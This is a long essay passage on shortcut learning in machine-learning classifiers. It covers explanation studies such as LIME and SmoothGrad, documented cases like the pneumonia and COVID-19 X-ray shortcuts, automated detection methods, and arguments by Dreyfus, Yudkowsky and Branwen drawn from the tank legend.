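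The 2022 study by Adebayo and colleagues added that group and a more important comparison. Its 200 participants, about half of whom had trained a machine-learning model, also rated dog-breed classifiers. The researchers told some of them that the classifier might be using irrelevant signals and told the others nothing. Besides SmoothGrad, they tested two explanations that are not heatmaps. One, TCAV, measures how much the output depends on a concept that the user supplies, such as stripes. The other lists the training pictures that most influenced a prediction. These are the median ratings:

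| Explanation | Sound, not warned | Faulty, not warned | Sound, warned | Faulty, warned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 4 | 3 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad | 4 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training pictures | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without a warning, people who saw explanations gave the faulty classifier a median rating of 3, compared with 4 for people who saw none. The explanations had some effect, but 3 is the middle of the scale and would hardly stop anyone from using the classifier. The only group that clearly rejected it had been warned and had TCAV. But TCAV can only test a concept someone has already thought of, so in this result it helped people confirm a suspected shortcut rather than discover one.

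A warning may matter even when the explanation is a heatmap, because people need a reason to look at the background. Participants in the husky experiment had a reason because the experimenters asked them how the classifier told the animals apart. Someone at work who is checking a classifier with a good test score gets no such prompt.

Adebayo and colleagues also tested the heatmaps without participants. They added a small text tag, a stripe pattern or a blurred background to the pictures of one class, so that they knew what the classifier had learned. The heatmaps marked the tag and the stripes but largely missed the blur. They also marked the tag when the classifier ignored it. On tagged dog photographs, the researchers compared each heatmap with an ideal one that marked only the tag, on a scale where 1 means identical. The heatmaps scored between 0.71 and 0.88 for a classifier that relied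 on the tag, and between 0.73 and 0.81 for one that ignored it. A bright tag on the heatmap was therefore almost no evidence that the classifier was using the tag.

*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) argues more hopefully that some methods may reveal shortcuts that nobody suspected in advance. But it relies on a computed measure of the explanations, so it shows at most that they contain the information, not whether a person would notice it.

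### Studies from 2025 and 2026

Some studies now use the husky story to warn participants about shortcuts. *Debugging Concept Bottleneck Models through Removal and Retraining* (2025) asked people to improve image classifiers by marking concepts the classifiers should not rely on. Its instructions say that the classifiers suffer from shortcut learning and give the wolf detector that learned snow as the classic example. This is a sensible way to get help with repairs, but it doesn't test whether people would have found the faulty concepts without being told to look.

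Explanations don't reliably help with other kinds of data either. *Improving understanding and trust in AI* (2026) randomly assigned people to four groups that saw a model's predictions for lists of feature values. One group saw no explanations, and another saw scores for the importance of each feature, which are much like LIME's coefficients. The other two saw counterfactuals, which describe how the input would have to change for the prediction to change. One of these groups saw the changes as single values and the other as ranges. Only the ranges significantly improved understanding and trust over no explanation.

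Some explanations can make a bad model look better. In *"Trust Junk" Leads to Unjustified Support for Highly Discriminatory Predictive Models* (2026), people judged a discriminatory model from incomplete explanations, and some also saw extra material such as accuracy statistics. The extra material led to support that the model did not deserve. This matters for shortcuts because a tank detector's makers would have shown a similar statistic, its high held-out score, beside its heatmaps.

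Doctors are a useful comparison because they know what the evidence should look like. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of clinical studies, describes a study in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time alone, 87.7% with an AI's predictions, and 88.5% when SmoothGrad heatmaps were added to the predictions. The increase from adding heatmaps was not statistically significant. Heatmaps therefore added little to ordinary diagnosis, but the study didn't plant a shortcut, so it didn't test whether they help doctors catch one. In another experiment the review describes, 118 people without medical training each saw one of three kinds of explanation. Altered versions of the scans gave them a better understanding than LIME or another heatmap method did.

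### Why LIME would explain the tank detector badly

Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledged that LIME could not explain a classifier that labels sepia-toned photographs "retro". The tank detector in the legend is very similar, at least in the versions where it learned overall brightness.

Suppose the tanks in the training photographs stood in the sun. The detector averages the brightness of a photograph, on a scale from 0 (black) to 255 (white), and outputs "tank" if the average is above 110. We give it a photograph made of four equal patches: sky (200), grass (150), trees (90) and a tank (40). The average is 480/4 = 120, so the detector outputs "tank".

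Now apply LIME to that average. If we hide the sky with a grey of brightness 100, the average falls to (100 + 150 + 90 + 40)/4 = 95. Hiding the grass lowers it to 107.5. Hiding the trees raises it to 122.5, and hiding the tank raises it to 135. Each patch contributes separately to an average, so LIME's linear model fits perfectly, and the coefficient of each patch is

(brightness of the patch − brightness of the fill) / 4.

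The coefficients therefore depend on the fill:

| Patch | Brightness | Grey fill (100) | Black fill (0) | Patch's own average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sky | 200 | 25 | 50 | 0 |
| Grass | 150 | 12.5 | 37.5 | 0 |
| Trees | 90 | −2.5 | 22.5 | 0 |
| Tank | 40 | −15 | 10 | 0 |

With grey fill, the sky and the grass count towards "tank" and the tank itself counts against it. With black fill, all four patches count towards it. The black column matches a formula that Garreau and Mardaoui (2021) derived in *What Does LIME Really See in Images?* for scores that are weighted sums of pixels. The formula multiplies each pixel's value by its weight and adds up the results over the patch. LIME's default fill is each patch's own average colour, which leaves the average brightness unchanged, so every coefficient is zero and the heatmap is blank.

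The grey-fill heatmap is of some use because it marks the sky and leaves the tank dark. But the classifier uses the average brightness of the whole photograph, so it would be wrong to conclude from the heatmap that it detects bright sky. If the same sky is above three dark patches of forest, each with a brightness of 60, the average is 95 and the classifier answers "no tank". A photograph of pale sand with no sky, at 130 throughout, gets "tank". If the makers responded to the heatmap by cropping the sky out of every training photograph, the remaining ground would still be brighter in the sunny ones, so they would probably get another brightness detector.

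The rule can still be found by plotting each grey-fill coefficient against the brightness of its patch, since the four points lie on a straight line. But a heatmap shows only where the patches are, and nobody would draw the graph without already suspecting brightness. *LIMEcraft* (2021) likewise criticises LIME in general for marking a region without showing which property of the region mattered. For text, Ribeiro and colleagues could add up a word's importance over many documents. They noted that images would need features that can be compared between photographs, such as the colours in each patch, and left that for later work.

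LIME would do better on Dreyfus and Dreyfus's version of the legend, in which the network learned to recognize shadows. Shadows have edges and positions, so a viewer who saw several of them marked could recognize them as the clue. The software would still have to divide the photograph into patches that separate the shadows from the trees, and use a fill that removes the shadows.

### Searching for shortcuts automatically

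A person can look at only a limited number of heatmaps, and has to guess what they have in common. Several recent systems give some of this work to language models. Bolaños, Ferrer and Fuentes (2026), in *Uncovering shortcut learning in audio classifiers by discovering recurring concepts*, extract the stretches of sound that best explain a classifier's decisions, have language models describe them, and have another model identify recurring themes in the descriptions. In recordings where the researchers controlled which sounds occurred together, this method reliably found the planted shortcuts, such as recognising applause by the laughter around it.

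*DEXTER* (2025) produces written explanations of what an image classifier uses. For the class "dog sled", none of a network's five most important features included a sled. The network was trained on ordinary photographs, so this finding is closer to a real shortcut than the husky classifier is. *DEXTER* also had 100 people rate how well its pictures matched the regions the classifier attended to. This tested whether the explanations looked right, but not whether people could use them to find a fault.

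These descriptions are guesses until someone tests them. Li, Lopez Camuñas and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Detection of Visual Attribute Reliance with a Self-Reflective Agent*, built a system that both proposes descriptions and tests them. A language model suggests a clue that the classifier may be using, then generates or edits pictures to check. Once it has an answer, it creates one set of pictures that should get high scores and another that should get low ones. If the classifier's scores don't separate the two sets well enough, the system revises its answer and starts again. It usually stops after two to four rounds.

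In one example, the system first concluded that a classifier recognised teddy bears better in educational settings. But in the test pictures, the highest scores went to bears that a child was playing with, so the system changed its answer. A heatmap could not have corrected the first guess.

Li and colleagues tested the system on 130 classifiers with 18 kinds of planted clue, and its answers improved with more rounds. They made these classifiers by combining an object detector with a second detector that lowered the score when the clue was missing. The right answer was therefore known, but such tidy rules may be easier to find than those a network learns in training. More convincingly, the system also found unplanted clues in two widely used networks. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, recognised teachers partly by their classrooms, and a version of the object detector YOLOv8 trained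 for self-driving cars relied on crosswalks to detect pedestrians.

The same approach works on text. In *UNMASK* (2026), a language model reads batches of training texts without their labels, suggests superficial patterns, and writes a short program to detect each one. The system later edits texts to test whether the patterns affect the classifier. It should easily find a pattern such as the word "Posting" in the newsgroup experiment.

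Researchers also increasingly use language models to judge which clues are acceptable. The system in *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (2026) changes the features that influence a classifier and uses votes from a model that handles both images and text to determine whether each change is relevant to the task. It then retrains the classifier on corrected examples. This saves a lot of human work, but the judging model could share the classifier's blind spots. All of these systems also need clues that a language model can describe. They could probably find brightness if they tested for it, but not the faint marks that resizing leaves in a picture.

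### Changing the picture

The most direct way to test for a shortcut is to change the suspected clue and see whether the answer changes. Adebayo and colleagues turned this into a number in 2022. Take pictures that lack the clue and that the classifier does not assign to class *j*, add the clue to each, and calculate

score = (pictures that now get the answer *j*) / (all pictures tested).

They called a classifier faulty if it scored above 0.85 and sound if it scored below 0.1 for every clue and class. To test the husky classifier this way, we would add snow to photographs it had called "husky" and count how many it then called "wolf". For the tank detector, we can remove the clue instead by darkening the whole photograph by 15 levels. The average brightness falls from 120 to 105, and the detector's answer changes to "no tank" although the tank is still there.

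To run this test, someone must first suspect a particular clue, and heatmaps can help suggest one. They work best when the clue is visible, sits in one part of the picture and is easy to name, as snow is. A wrong suggestion does little harm if someone tests it before acting on it. But a heatmap that looks fine is weak evidence that the classifier is sound, because the clue may be a blur, the overall brightness or some detail of a fox's ear.

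Another test, which doesn't require anyone to guess the clue, is to remove the object and see whether the classifier still gives the same answer. In 2020, Adebayo and colleagues trained a network on pictures of birds against the sky and dogs in a bamboo forest, then showed it the backgrounds alone. It was right 97% of the time. The same test works on the tank detector. If we paint over the tank with trees of brightness 90, the average rises to 132.5 and the answer is still "tank". This would show us that the program doesn't need a tank, though not that it measures brightness.

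The background test shows that the network can classify an image from the background alone, but it doesn't show that the network ignores the animals. Finding out which influences its answer more requires images where the two conflict, such as a bird in the bamboo or a dog against the sky. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) advises changing only one concept at a time when editing images, and warns that a network can change its answer because of tiny alterations that look like random noise to people. A careless cut-out might also leave marks that affect the answer.

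People can still contribute by judging the edited pictures. In some experiments in *Mitigating Clever Hans Strategies in Image Classifiers through Generating Counterexamples* (2025), a person sees each original photograph beside an altered version and decides whether to add the altered one to the training set. The researchers compare this with accepting or rejecting pictures at random, to check that any improvement comes from the judgements rather than from having more pictures. This requires less of people than interpreting a heatmap, because they only have to say whether an animal is still a wolf after the snow has gone, not work out how the classifier made its decision.

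## Which documented failures resemble the stories?

The husky paper also describes a text classifier that is a better example than the husky one, because it learned the wrong clues without anyone planting them. Ribeiro and colleagues trained it on 20 Newsgroups, a well-known collection, to separate posts about atheism from posts about Christianity. Its accuracy fell from 94.0% on held-out posts to 57.3% on web pages. They had gathered 1,638 pages, half on each subject, so random variation would seldom have moved the second score by more than two or three points.

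The word "Posting" appeared in the message headers of 22% of training posts, and 99% of those posts came from the atheism group. If each group supplied half of the posts, a program could classify about 72% of them correctly from this word alone, by labeling every post that contains it "atheism" and the rest "Christianity." The first label would be correct for 0.22 × 0.99, or 21.8%, of all posts, and the second for another 49.8%. Removing the headers did not solve the problem, because the classifier then relied on the names of people who posted often.

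The shortcuts explain only part of the fall in accuracy from 94.0% to 57.3%. People write web pages differently from newsgroup posts, so a classifier that used only religious vocabulary would probably have lost some accuracy too. The version trained after people deleted many of the bad clues also fell, from 88.6% to 69.0%. The safest measure of the damage from the shortcuts is the 11.7-point gap between the two versions on the web pages. On those pages, the original kept about a sixth of its advantage over guessing (7.3 points out of 44.0), and the cleaned version kept about half (19.0 out of 38.6).

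The clues were easy to remove once people could see them. In another experiment, workers from Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs, looked at LIME's explanations of ten posts and marked words the classifier should not use. Ribeiro and colleagues retrained it without those words and repeated the process with new workers, for three rounds in all. The workers had no expertise in machine learning and did not know about the web pages. The three rounds took just under 11 minutes of work and removed about 200 words, and the resulting classifiers did much better on the web pages.

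This was a text classifier that nobody used outside the experiment. But it has three advantages over the husky classifier: the clue arose by accident in a collection that many researchers used, the drop in performance was measured, and there is a repaired version to compare it with.

### Bubbles, boats and a watermark

The accident most like the tank story happened to Thomas Dietterich, a machine-learning researcher at Oregon State University whose group was building programs to identify insects. *The Neural Net Tank Urban Legend* quotes his account. The group kept 54 kinds of insect in vials of alcohol, in boxes sorted by kind, and student workers photographed one box at a time. Bubbles formed in the alcohol and looked different on different days. The trained classifier did surprisingly well, but a heatmap showed that it relied on the bubbles rather than the insects.

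Dietterich knew the tank story and was embarrassed to have made the same mistake. His lesson was to "always randomize even if you don't know what you are controlling for". If the students had photographed the insects in random order, each day's bubbles would have appeared with many kinds of insect and would not have predicted the kind. Splitting the finished photographs at random does not help, because each kind is still paired with its own day in both halves.

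The bubbles also weaken the argument that having many categories protects against shortcuts. Bubbles can form a different pattern in every session, whereas weather has only a few kinds. If each session covers one kind of insect, bubble patterns alone can identify all 54 kinds.

Dietterich's account is first-hand, and he had little reason to invent a story that embarrassed him, but it gives no accuracy figures and mentions no test on new photographs. Oregon State University's website for the project, *Insect Identification for Environmental Monitoring and Ecological Science*, confirms that the group photographed insects in alcohol but does not mention bubbles. It also describes software that cut the insects in one collection out of their backgrounds. This would have removed most of the bubbles, so the classifier in Dietterich's account presumably used photographs with their backgrounds intact.

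Entrants in a contest on Kaggle, a website that hosts machine-learning competitions, had to identify fish in photographs taken on fishing boats. The photographs contained a similar clue, because the boat predicted the fish. In a 2017 article that Branwen summarises, Gidi Shperber wrote that pretrained networks solved the problem almost immediately and then failed on the separate pictures used to judge entries. Branwen does not say how much their performance fell.

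The classifier that recognised horses by a copyright watermark comes from the 2019 comparison by Lapuschkin and colleagues on PASCAL VOC, a standard collection of photographs. This fits the definition of dataset bias better than that of overfitting, which is what Branwen calls it. If a photographer or website marks all its horse pictures, a random split puts marked pictures in both the training and test sets, so a program can score well on the test by finding the mark. Branwen's summary does not include the classifier's results on horses without the mark.

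Li and colleagues automatically found two more examples in 2025, both involving clues that nobody had planted. CLIP's use of classrooms to recognise teachers may not reduce its accuracy much, since many photographs of teachers do show classrooms. The pedestrian detector's use of crosswalks is more worrying, because a car also has to detect people who cross the road elsewhere.

### Pneumonia and the hospital

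The best-measured accidental case with images involves chest X-rays. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) covers 158,323 X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. The reports noted pneumonia in 34.2% of Mount Sinai's X-rays, but in only 1.2% of the NIH's and 1.0% of Indiana's. Most of Mount Sinai's X-rays were of inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, and the software that processed its reports counted pneumonia even when a radiologist mentioned it only as a possibility.

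A network that can tell where an X-ray comes from therefore has a strong clue to whether it shows pneumonia. Zech and colleagues measured performance by AUC (area under the curve), the probability that the network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with pneumonia than to a randomly chosen one without, with a tie counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect network gives 1.

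Now consider a rule that ignores the picture and scores every Mount Sinai X-ray above every NIH one. Let *p* be the share of pneumonia cases that come from Mount Sinai, and *q* the share of the other X-rays that do. The rule ranks a pair correctly with probability *p*(1 − *q*) and wrongly with probability (1 − *p*)*q*, and otherwise the two tie. This gives

AUC = ½ + ½[*p*(1 − *q*) − (1 − *p*)*q*] = ½ + (*p* − *q*)/2.

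From the pneumonia rates and the sizes of the two test sets, *p* is about 0.92 and *q* about 0.20, so the AUC should be about 0.86. Zech and colleagues tried such a rule and measured 0.861. The networks, which did see the pictures, scored as follows:

| Trained on | AUC on held-out X-rays from the same source | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| NIH | 0.750 | 0.725 |
| Mount Sinai | 0.802 | 0.756 |
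| Both together | 0.931 | 0.815 |

The network trained on both sources looks excellent on the pooled test, with an AUC of 0.931. But its AUC was only 0.733 on the NIH's held-out X-rays and 0.805 on Mount Sinai's, about the same as the networks trained at each place. Knowing the hospital system does not help to rank patients within that system, so much of the 0.931 came from telling the two sources apart. Anyone could have discovered this by scoring the two sources separately in the original held-out test, without collecting new X-rays.

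In Indiana, this network's AUC fell by 0.116, which means the share of pairs it ranked wrongly rose from 6.9% to 18.5%. It still had the highest score of the three networks there, although their order is uncertain because Indiana's collection contained only 39 cases of pneumonia. There is no sign that pooling the data ruined the network, and the shortcut mainly made it look better than it was.

The shortcut could do more harm when pneumonia rates differed more between hospitals. Zech and colleagues drew new training sets that differed only in how the pneumonia cases were distributed between Mount Sinai and the NIH. With a rate of 5% at both, the AUC was 0.739 on the pooled test and 0.732 in Indiana. With 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, it rose to 0.899 on the pooled test and fell to 0.641 in Indiana. The size of that fall is uncertain because there were few Indiana cases, but the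 pattern is good evidence that the difference in rates caused the inflated score.

A separate network identified the source of 99.95% of the NIH's test X-rays and 99.98% of Mount Sinai's. One clue was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left or right. Covering the token would not have removed the problem, because other parts of the image also revealed the source. When Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 squares, an average of about 36 squares were each enough to identify the source with at least 95% certainty.

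Using data from one hospital would not necessarily have removed the problem either. A network identified whether each of 6,254 portable X-rays came from Mount Sinai's emergency department or its inpatient wards without an error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the hospital's archive stored the emergency X-rays with black and white reversed. The researchers noticed this only when they went back and looked at the X-rays.

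These networks were built for a study, and nobody used them to treat patients. The study is still much stronger evidence of an accidental shortcut than a heatmap and an anecdote, because it includes data from a new hospital, a rule that predicts from the hospital alone, and a test that varies the suspected cause.

### COVID-19 and the source of the pictures

During the COVID-19 pandemic, many teams built X-ray classifiers from collections with an even stronger bias. They took all their images of patients with COVID-19 from one source and those of other people from another, so any difference between the sources predicted the diagnosis perfectly, as the weather predicts the tanks in the legend.

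DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, built classifiers modeled on published ones. The positive examples were 408 X-rays from 262 patients, mostly copied from figures in scientific papers and from websites. The negative examples came from the NIH's collection of 112,120 X-rays. The networks did very well on held-out X-rays but lost half of their predictive performance on X-rays from Spain.

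DeGrave and colleagues considered other explanations. Simpler models had the same problem, so the size of the network did not explain it. The Spanish X-rays could also be harder for any classifier, because published figures may show more obvious disease than ordinary hospital X-rays do. But the performance gap remained when the researchers counted a Spanish X-ray as positive only if a radiologist had seen signs of COVID-19 in it.

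Heatmaps highlighted the left-and-right markers, arrows added for publication, and the edges of the pictures. The researchers then changed the suspected clues, which the husky experiment did not do. Putting a marker typical of the positive collection into a negative picture raised the predicted odds of COVID-19, and the reverse swap lowered them. Swapping random patches of the same size had a significantly smaller effect. Moving a patient's collarbones to the top edge of the picture also raised the odds, because patients in the two collections had been positioned differently.

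A better-matched collection did not solve the problem. DeGrave and colleagues trained other networks on a single research team's published collection of positive and negative X-rays from the same region of Spain. These networks also did well on held-out X-rays from this collection and badly on the other collection.

Age was another likely clue. *Machine learning applied on chest x-ray can aid in the diagnosis* (2021), a study from Lombardy, found that most published COVID-19 papers had taken their non-COVID X-rays from a collection of images of children aged one to five in Guangzhou, China. A network given X-rays of adults with COVID-19 and small children without it could score well by telling adults from children. The study did not show that any particular network had done this.

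*Deep Learning Models May Spuriously Classify Covid-19 from X-ray Images* (2021) used 655 X-rays of patients with COVID-19 and 1,069 of patients with other kinds of pneumonia, and reached a similar conclusion to DeGrave and colleagues. The second group's X-rays were all taken before the pandemic, so the two groups differed in date as well as disease.

There is therefore strong evidence that collecting pictures this way produces shortcuts, but weaker evidence about any one published classifier, because DeGrave and colleagues trained their own networks instead of testing the originals. Their figure of one half also does not precisely measure how much the networks relied on shortcuts, because some shortcuts work in both places, a limitation of every test of this kind. For example, the networks could recognise a patient's sex in both American and Spanish X-rays. If men are more likely to have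 COVID-19 in both collections, part of the remaining performance has nothing to do with the lungs.

### The Air Force's missile detector

The modern case closest in setting to the tank story is an experimental US Air Force program for recognising targets. Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate* reported a talk in which Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior intelligence officer, described the program. Air & Space Forces Magazine's daily news summary, *Ukraine defense*, carried the story on 13 December 2021.

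The program first did well with data from a sensor that looked for a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. Then it received data from another sensor, which looked for several missiles from almost directly overhead. Simpson said it was right perhaps 25% of the time but "confident that it was right 90 percent of the time". He blamed the training data.

This is a named officer describing a failure in his own service, which is more than anyone has found for the tank story. But Simpson didn't give the number of pictures or the exact score for the original conditions, or explain what counted as a right answer. No technical report fills these gaps.

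It is also unclear whether the program used a shortcut. The sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed at once. The program may have learned what a missile looks like from the side, which is part of what its makers wanted, and failed because a missile looks different from above. A tank detector that has learned to recognise the weather, by contrast, fails because it never learned anything about tanks. Simpson's example does show that a target recogniser can do badly under new conditions while reporting high confidence.

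### Doubtful cases

Two popular examples concern skin cancer. In one, a classifier by Esteva and colleagues was more likely to call a growth malignant if the photograph contained a ruler, because dermatologists tend to measure the growths that worry them. In the other, Winkler and colleagues (2019) tested Moleanalyzer-Pro, a commercial program, on photographs of the same growths with and without purple ink. Doctors mark suspicious spots with this ink, and the marks raised the program's estimate of the chance of cancer.

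Branwen doubts that the ruler and ink cases are examples of dataset bias. If doctors everywhere measure and mark the growths that worry them, rulers and ink will predict cancer in the clinic as well as in the training pictures, and the classifier should remain accurate at other hospitals. Branwen adds that Esteva's classifier did well on independent tests, and that the ruler problem appeared in press coverage rather than in the paper.

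The objection is fair, but the clue can still do harm. A ruler reflects a doctor's suspicion, so a classifier meant to give that doctor a second opinion may partly be repeating the first. Photographs that people take at home with their phones will have no ruler or ink, and the classifier may underestimate the danger. Whether the ruler counts as a shortcut depends on what the classifier is for. Branwen proposes a field trial in the places where people would use it, which could settle the question.

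The Soviet anti-tank dogs of the Second World War are a weaker example. According to the usual account, which Branwen repeats without giving an original record, the army used its own diesel tanks to train dogs to approach tanks. In battle, the dogs supposedly recognised the smell of diesel and went to Soviet tanks instead of German ones, which burned petrol. This would be a shortcut learned by a dog rather than a classifier. Branwen also says that the programme failed for several reasons. Even if the dogs did run to the wrong tanks, somebody inferred the reason afterwards, and a familiar shape or engine noise might also explain this.

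Branwen also lists as a possible case a 2016 study by Wu and Zhang, who trained networks to tell criminals from other people by their faces. The criminals' photographs were government identity portraits, while most of the others were portraits that companies had taken for their websites. As in the COVID-19 collections, each group's images came from a separate source, so the networks could have learned the style of the portrait. Branwen knows of no direct attempt to replicate the study that would show whether they did.

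### How often does dataset bias ruin a system in use?

Branwen knows of most of these accidents and still concludes that dataset bias is "real but exaggerated by the tank story". People routinely use neural networks in settings unlike those the networks were trained for, with considerable success. Branwen sees few deployed systems that bias has made useless, and expects the problem to limit itself because a biased system makes mistakes in use, and those mistakes can become training examples that contradict the shortcut.

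By that standard, none of the accidents above counts against Branwen's claim. The newsgroup classifier came closest to being useless, but it was part of an experiment. The Air Force's program was also experimental, the insect and fish classifiers had not gone into use, and the pneumonia networks kept much of their performance in Indiana.

Evidence also suggests that careful data collection helps. In *Multi-centre benchmarking of deep learning models*, Harkness, Frangi and colleagues (2024) retrained ten published designs for COVID-19 classifiers on 20,515 X-ray examinations from 25 British hospitals. Despite the best-known weakness of the earlier classifiers, the retrained versions performed about as well as radiologists on National Health Service patients. This suggests that the designs were usable and that the earlier data collections caused much of the trouble.

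The same networks did poorly on 852 X-rays from a hospital in Granada, Spain. That result is hard to interpret because the Spanish collection differed in several ways. Its makers had selected and cropped the pictures, and 76 of its 426 positive cases showed no visible sign of COVID-19, so no classifier could find them by looking at the lungs. The networks also failed routinely on mild cases and on patients with other lung diseases, the patients for whom a doctor would most want help. Both a shortcut and the difficulty of the task could contribute to such failures.

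*Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) compared four X-ray collections, using networks designed to detect particular differences between positive and negative images. The networks found differences in sharpness and contrast in COVIDx, a popular collection that computer scientists had assembled, but found neither in three collections that medical professionals had curated. This supports the view that shortcuts are avoidable, at least for those two clues, but it is weak evidence of how common they are. One biased collection out of four would be compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1% to about 80% even if the four were a random sample, which they were not.

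Branwen's claim that standard held-out tests caught most of the listed accidents is less convincing. It may be true of the fish contest, if the separate judging pictures count as a standard test. But the newsgroup classifier passed its held-out test with 94.0%, and a heatmap, not a held-out test, revealed the bubbles in the insect case. In the pneumonia study, the ordinary test gave the misleading score.

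The demand for systems that are "entirely useless" is also very strict, because it excludes programs that have serious faults but still do better than guessing. A hospital that bought the pooled pneumonia network because of its AUC of 0.931, for example, would have got a program that ranked more than twice as many pairs wrongly as advertised.

Good performance in a new place does not rule out a shortcut either. Zech and colleagues point out that many X-rays of collapsed lungs show the chest tube used to treat the condition. A network that learned to find the tube might score well in every hospital that uses chest tubes and still miss patients who have not yet been treated. Much of Branwen's evidence comes from studies that measure only how far accuracy falls between collections, and such studies would not reveal this failure.

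The claim that bias limits itself holds only if someone finds out the right answer and feeds it back. That happens readily when a person corrects a photo label, but it is much less certain when a program clears a patient who goes to a different hospital a week later. Defense One reports that the military has trouble getting pictures of Chinese or Russian missiles from more than one angle, so a target recogniser might have few corrections to learn from before it was needed.

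The COVID-19 classifiers can support either side. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) cites a systematic review which found that radiology still lacked models fit for clinical use a year into the pandemic. It names shortcut learning as a major reason. Branwen could reply that the safeguards worked, since researchers exposed the fault and the models stayed out of clinics. But dozens of products that never become usable are also a loss, and a list of failures in use would omit them.

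Counting published cases does not show how common the problem is. Researchers write papers about striking failures and seldom about classifiers that turned out to be fine, and companies have little reason to publicise faults in their products. To get a useful estimate, researchers would need to list systems in use, test each one at a new site with the suspected clues altered, and report the ones that work too.

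Until someone does that, how a collection was put together is a better guide than any overall rate. In the insect, COVID-19 X-ray and criminal-portrait collections, different classes came from different sessions or sources, as in the tank story. With data like that, a shortcut is almost certainly available, and a high held-out score is weak evidence that the classifier has learned anything else. Mixing the classes within each session or source removes the most obvious clue, though one hospital can contain more than one source, as Mount Sinai did with its two kinds of scanner.

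## What has been argued from the tank story?

Dreyfus and Dreyfus used the tank story in 1992 to argue that a network must have a lot in common with the human brain before it can share our sense of what matters. Yudkowsky used it in 2008 to argue that labelled examples cannot reliably teach a machine what people value. Branwen thinks the story draws attention to the lesser of two dangers. None of these arguments depends on the tank failure having happened, but each includes a step that the story could not support even if it were true.

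### Does a network need a brain like ours?

Dreyfus and Dreyfus called the failure "creative but unintelligent generalization" in the passage that *Detecting Tanks* reprints. In their version, the network classified held-out pictures correctly, so it did generalise, but it relied on something the tank pictures shared other than the tanks.

Their argument starts from the idea that people and networks both judge new cases by their similarity to old ones. Any two pictures are alike in countless ways, and the examples don't determine which ones count. A picture of a tank in a sunny wood resembles a picture of an empty sunny wood because both have similar shadows, and resembles a picture of a tank in a cloudy wood because both contain a tank. People largely agree on which similarities count because they have similar brains. They conclude that a network must share a great deal with the human brain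 to generalise as we do.

The point about similarity is sound, and the star-and-moon network demonstrates it without the tank story. The conclusion is much stronger because it covers every possible network. A failed tank detector would show only that one network lacked our sense of what matters. The conclusion would be false if any network had this sense without being much like a brain.

Such networks exist for everyday objects. The complete Inception v3 recognised the husky despite the snow. These networks resemble the brain only slightly, though defenders of the argument could reply that convolutional networks took some inspiration from it, as Branwen notes. Inception learned from labelled still pictures, with no body and no needs, and vision transformers have less of the built-in preference for edges and shapes. The labels probably account for much of what Dreyfus and Dreyfus attributed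 to the brain. To score well on a collection with 1,000 categories that people chose, a network must make many of the same distinctions that people make.

A weaker conclusion still holds, which is that a network can classify nearly every normal photograph as we would and still use a different notion of similarity. As evidence, Branwen points to adversarial examples, inputs that someone has altered specifically to make a network fail, even though it works well on ordinary ones.

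A human brain probably would not have avoided the mistake either. Someone who was shown the training photographs in two piles, told nothing about tanks, and asked to sort more might well sort them by the weather. The researchers looked for tanks because they knew the project's purpose, while the network had only the labels. If the story about the Soviet anti-tank dogs is true, the dogs made a similar mistake, even though their brains are much more like ours than any network is.

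### Many concepts fit the same examples

Yudkowsky was attacking a proposal by Bill Hibbard. In 2001 Hibbard suggested building machines that learn to recognise happiness in people's faces, voices and body language, then making this the basis of a more intelligent machine's values. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces. The argument has five steps:

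1. Any realistic set of labelled examples fits an enormous number of concepts.
2. Which concept a machine learns depends on its inductive bias, the tendency of its learning procedure to prefer some rules to others.
3. The concept people have in mind depends on their values, including some that they consult only when a strange case comes up.
4. A very capable machine will meet strange cases, or create them.
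5. It may therefore have learned a concept that matches ours on every training example and departs from it later.

The argument begins by counting the possible concepts. A black-and-white picture 256 pixels on a side has 65,536 pixels, so there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ possible pictures. Each concept is a yes-or-no labeling of all those pictures, so the number of possible concepts is 2 to the power of 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶.

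A two-by-two picture has four binary pixels, so there are 16 possible pictures and 2¹⁶, or 65,536, concepts. Each label rules out half of the remaining concepts, so after ten labels, 2⁶ = 64 still fit. For any of the six unlabelled pictures, 32 of those concepts give the label yes and 32 give no, so without some inductive bias, the ten labels don't help classify an eleventh picture.

Later readers of the post objected that counting concepts is irrelevant, because no learning procedure picks one at random. They are right that the count can't predict failure. If it could, no network would ever recognise a new photograph. But the count does show how much depends on inductive bias, which is what Yudkowsky used it for. Experiments have to settle whether the bias of real networks suits our purposes.

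Yudkowsky says the tank story "might or might not be fact", and the argument does not depend on whether it is true. The story illustrates the first two steps, as the star-and-moon network could. It does not support the third and fourth, because the army's problem was much easier than the one Yudkowsky had in mind. A photograph of a tank in the sun would have exposed the weather rule, but people cannot supply examples of a case they have not imagined. Yudkowsky's example is a machine that learns the difference between living and dead people from pictures of ancient Greece. It could not learn from them whether switching off a brain-damaged patient's life support is murder, because no ancient Greek was on life support.

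### Replies to Yudkowsky

Hibbard replied that anyone able to build a superintelligence could also build a system that recognised human expressions better than people do, and that tiny smiley faces would certainly not fool it. Yudkowsky answered that telling a face from a molecular smiley is trivial, but that knowing whether both should count as smiles is hard because it depends on what people want. Yudkowsky has the better case here, although adding drawings of faces to the training set as negative examples might well fix this error.

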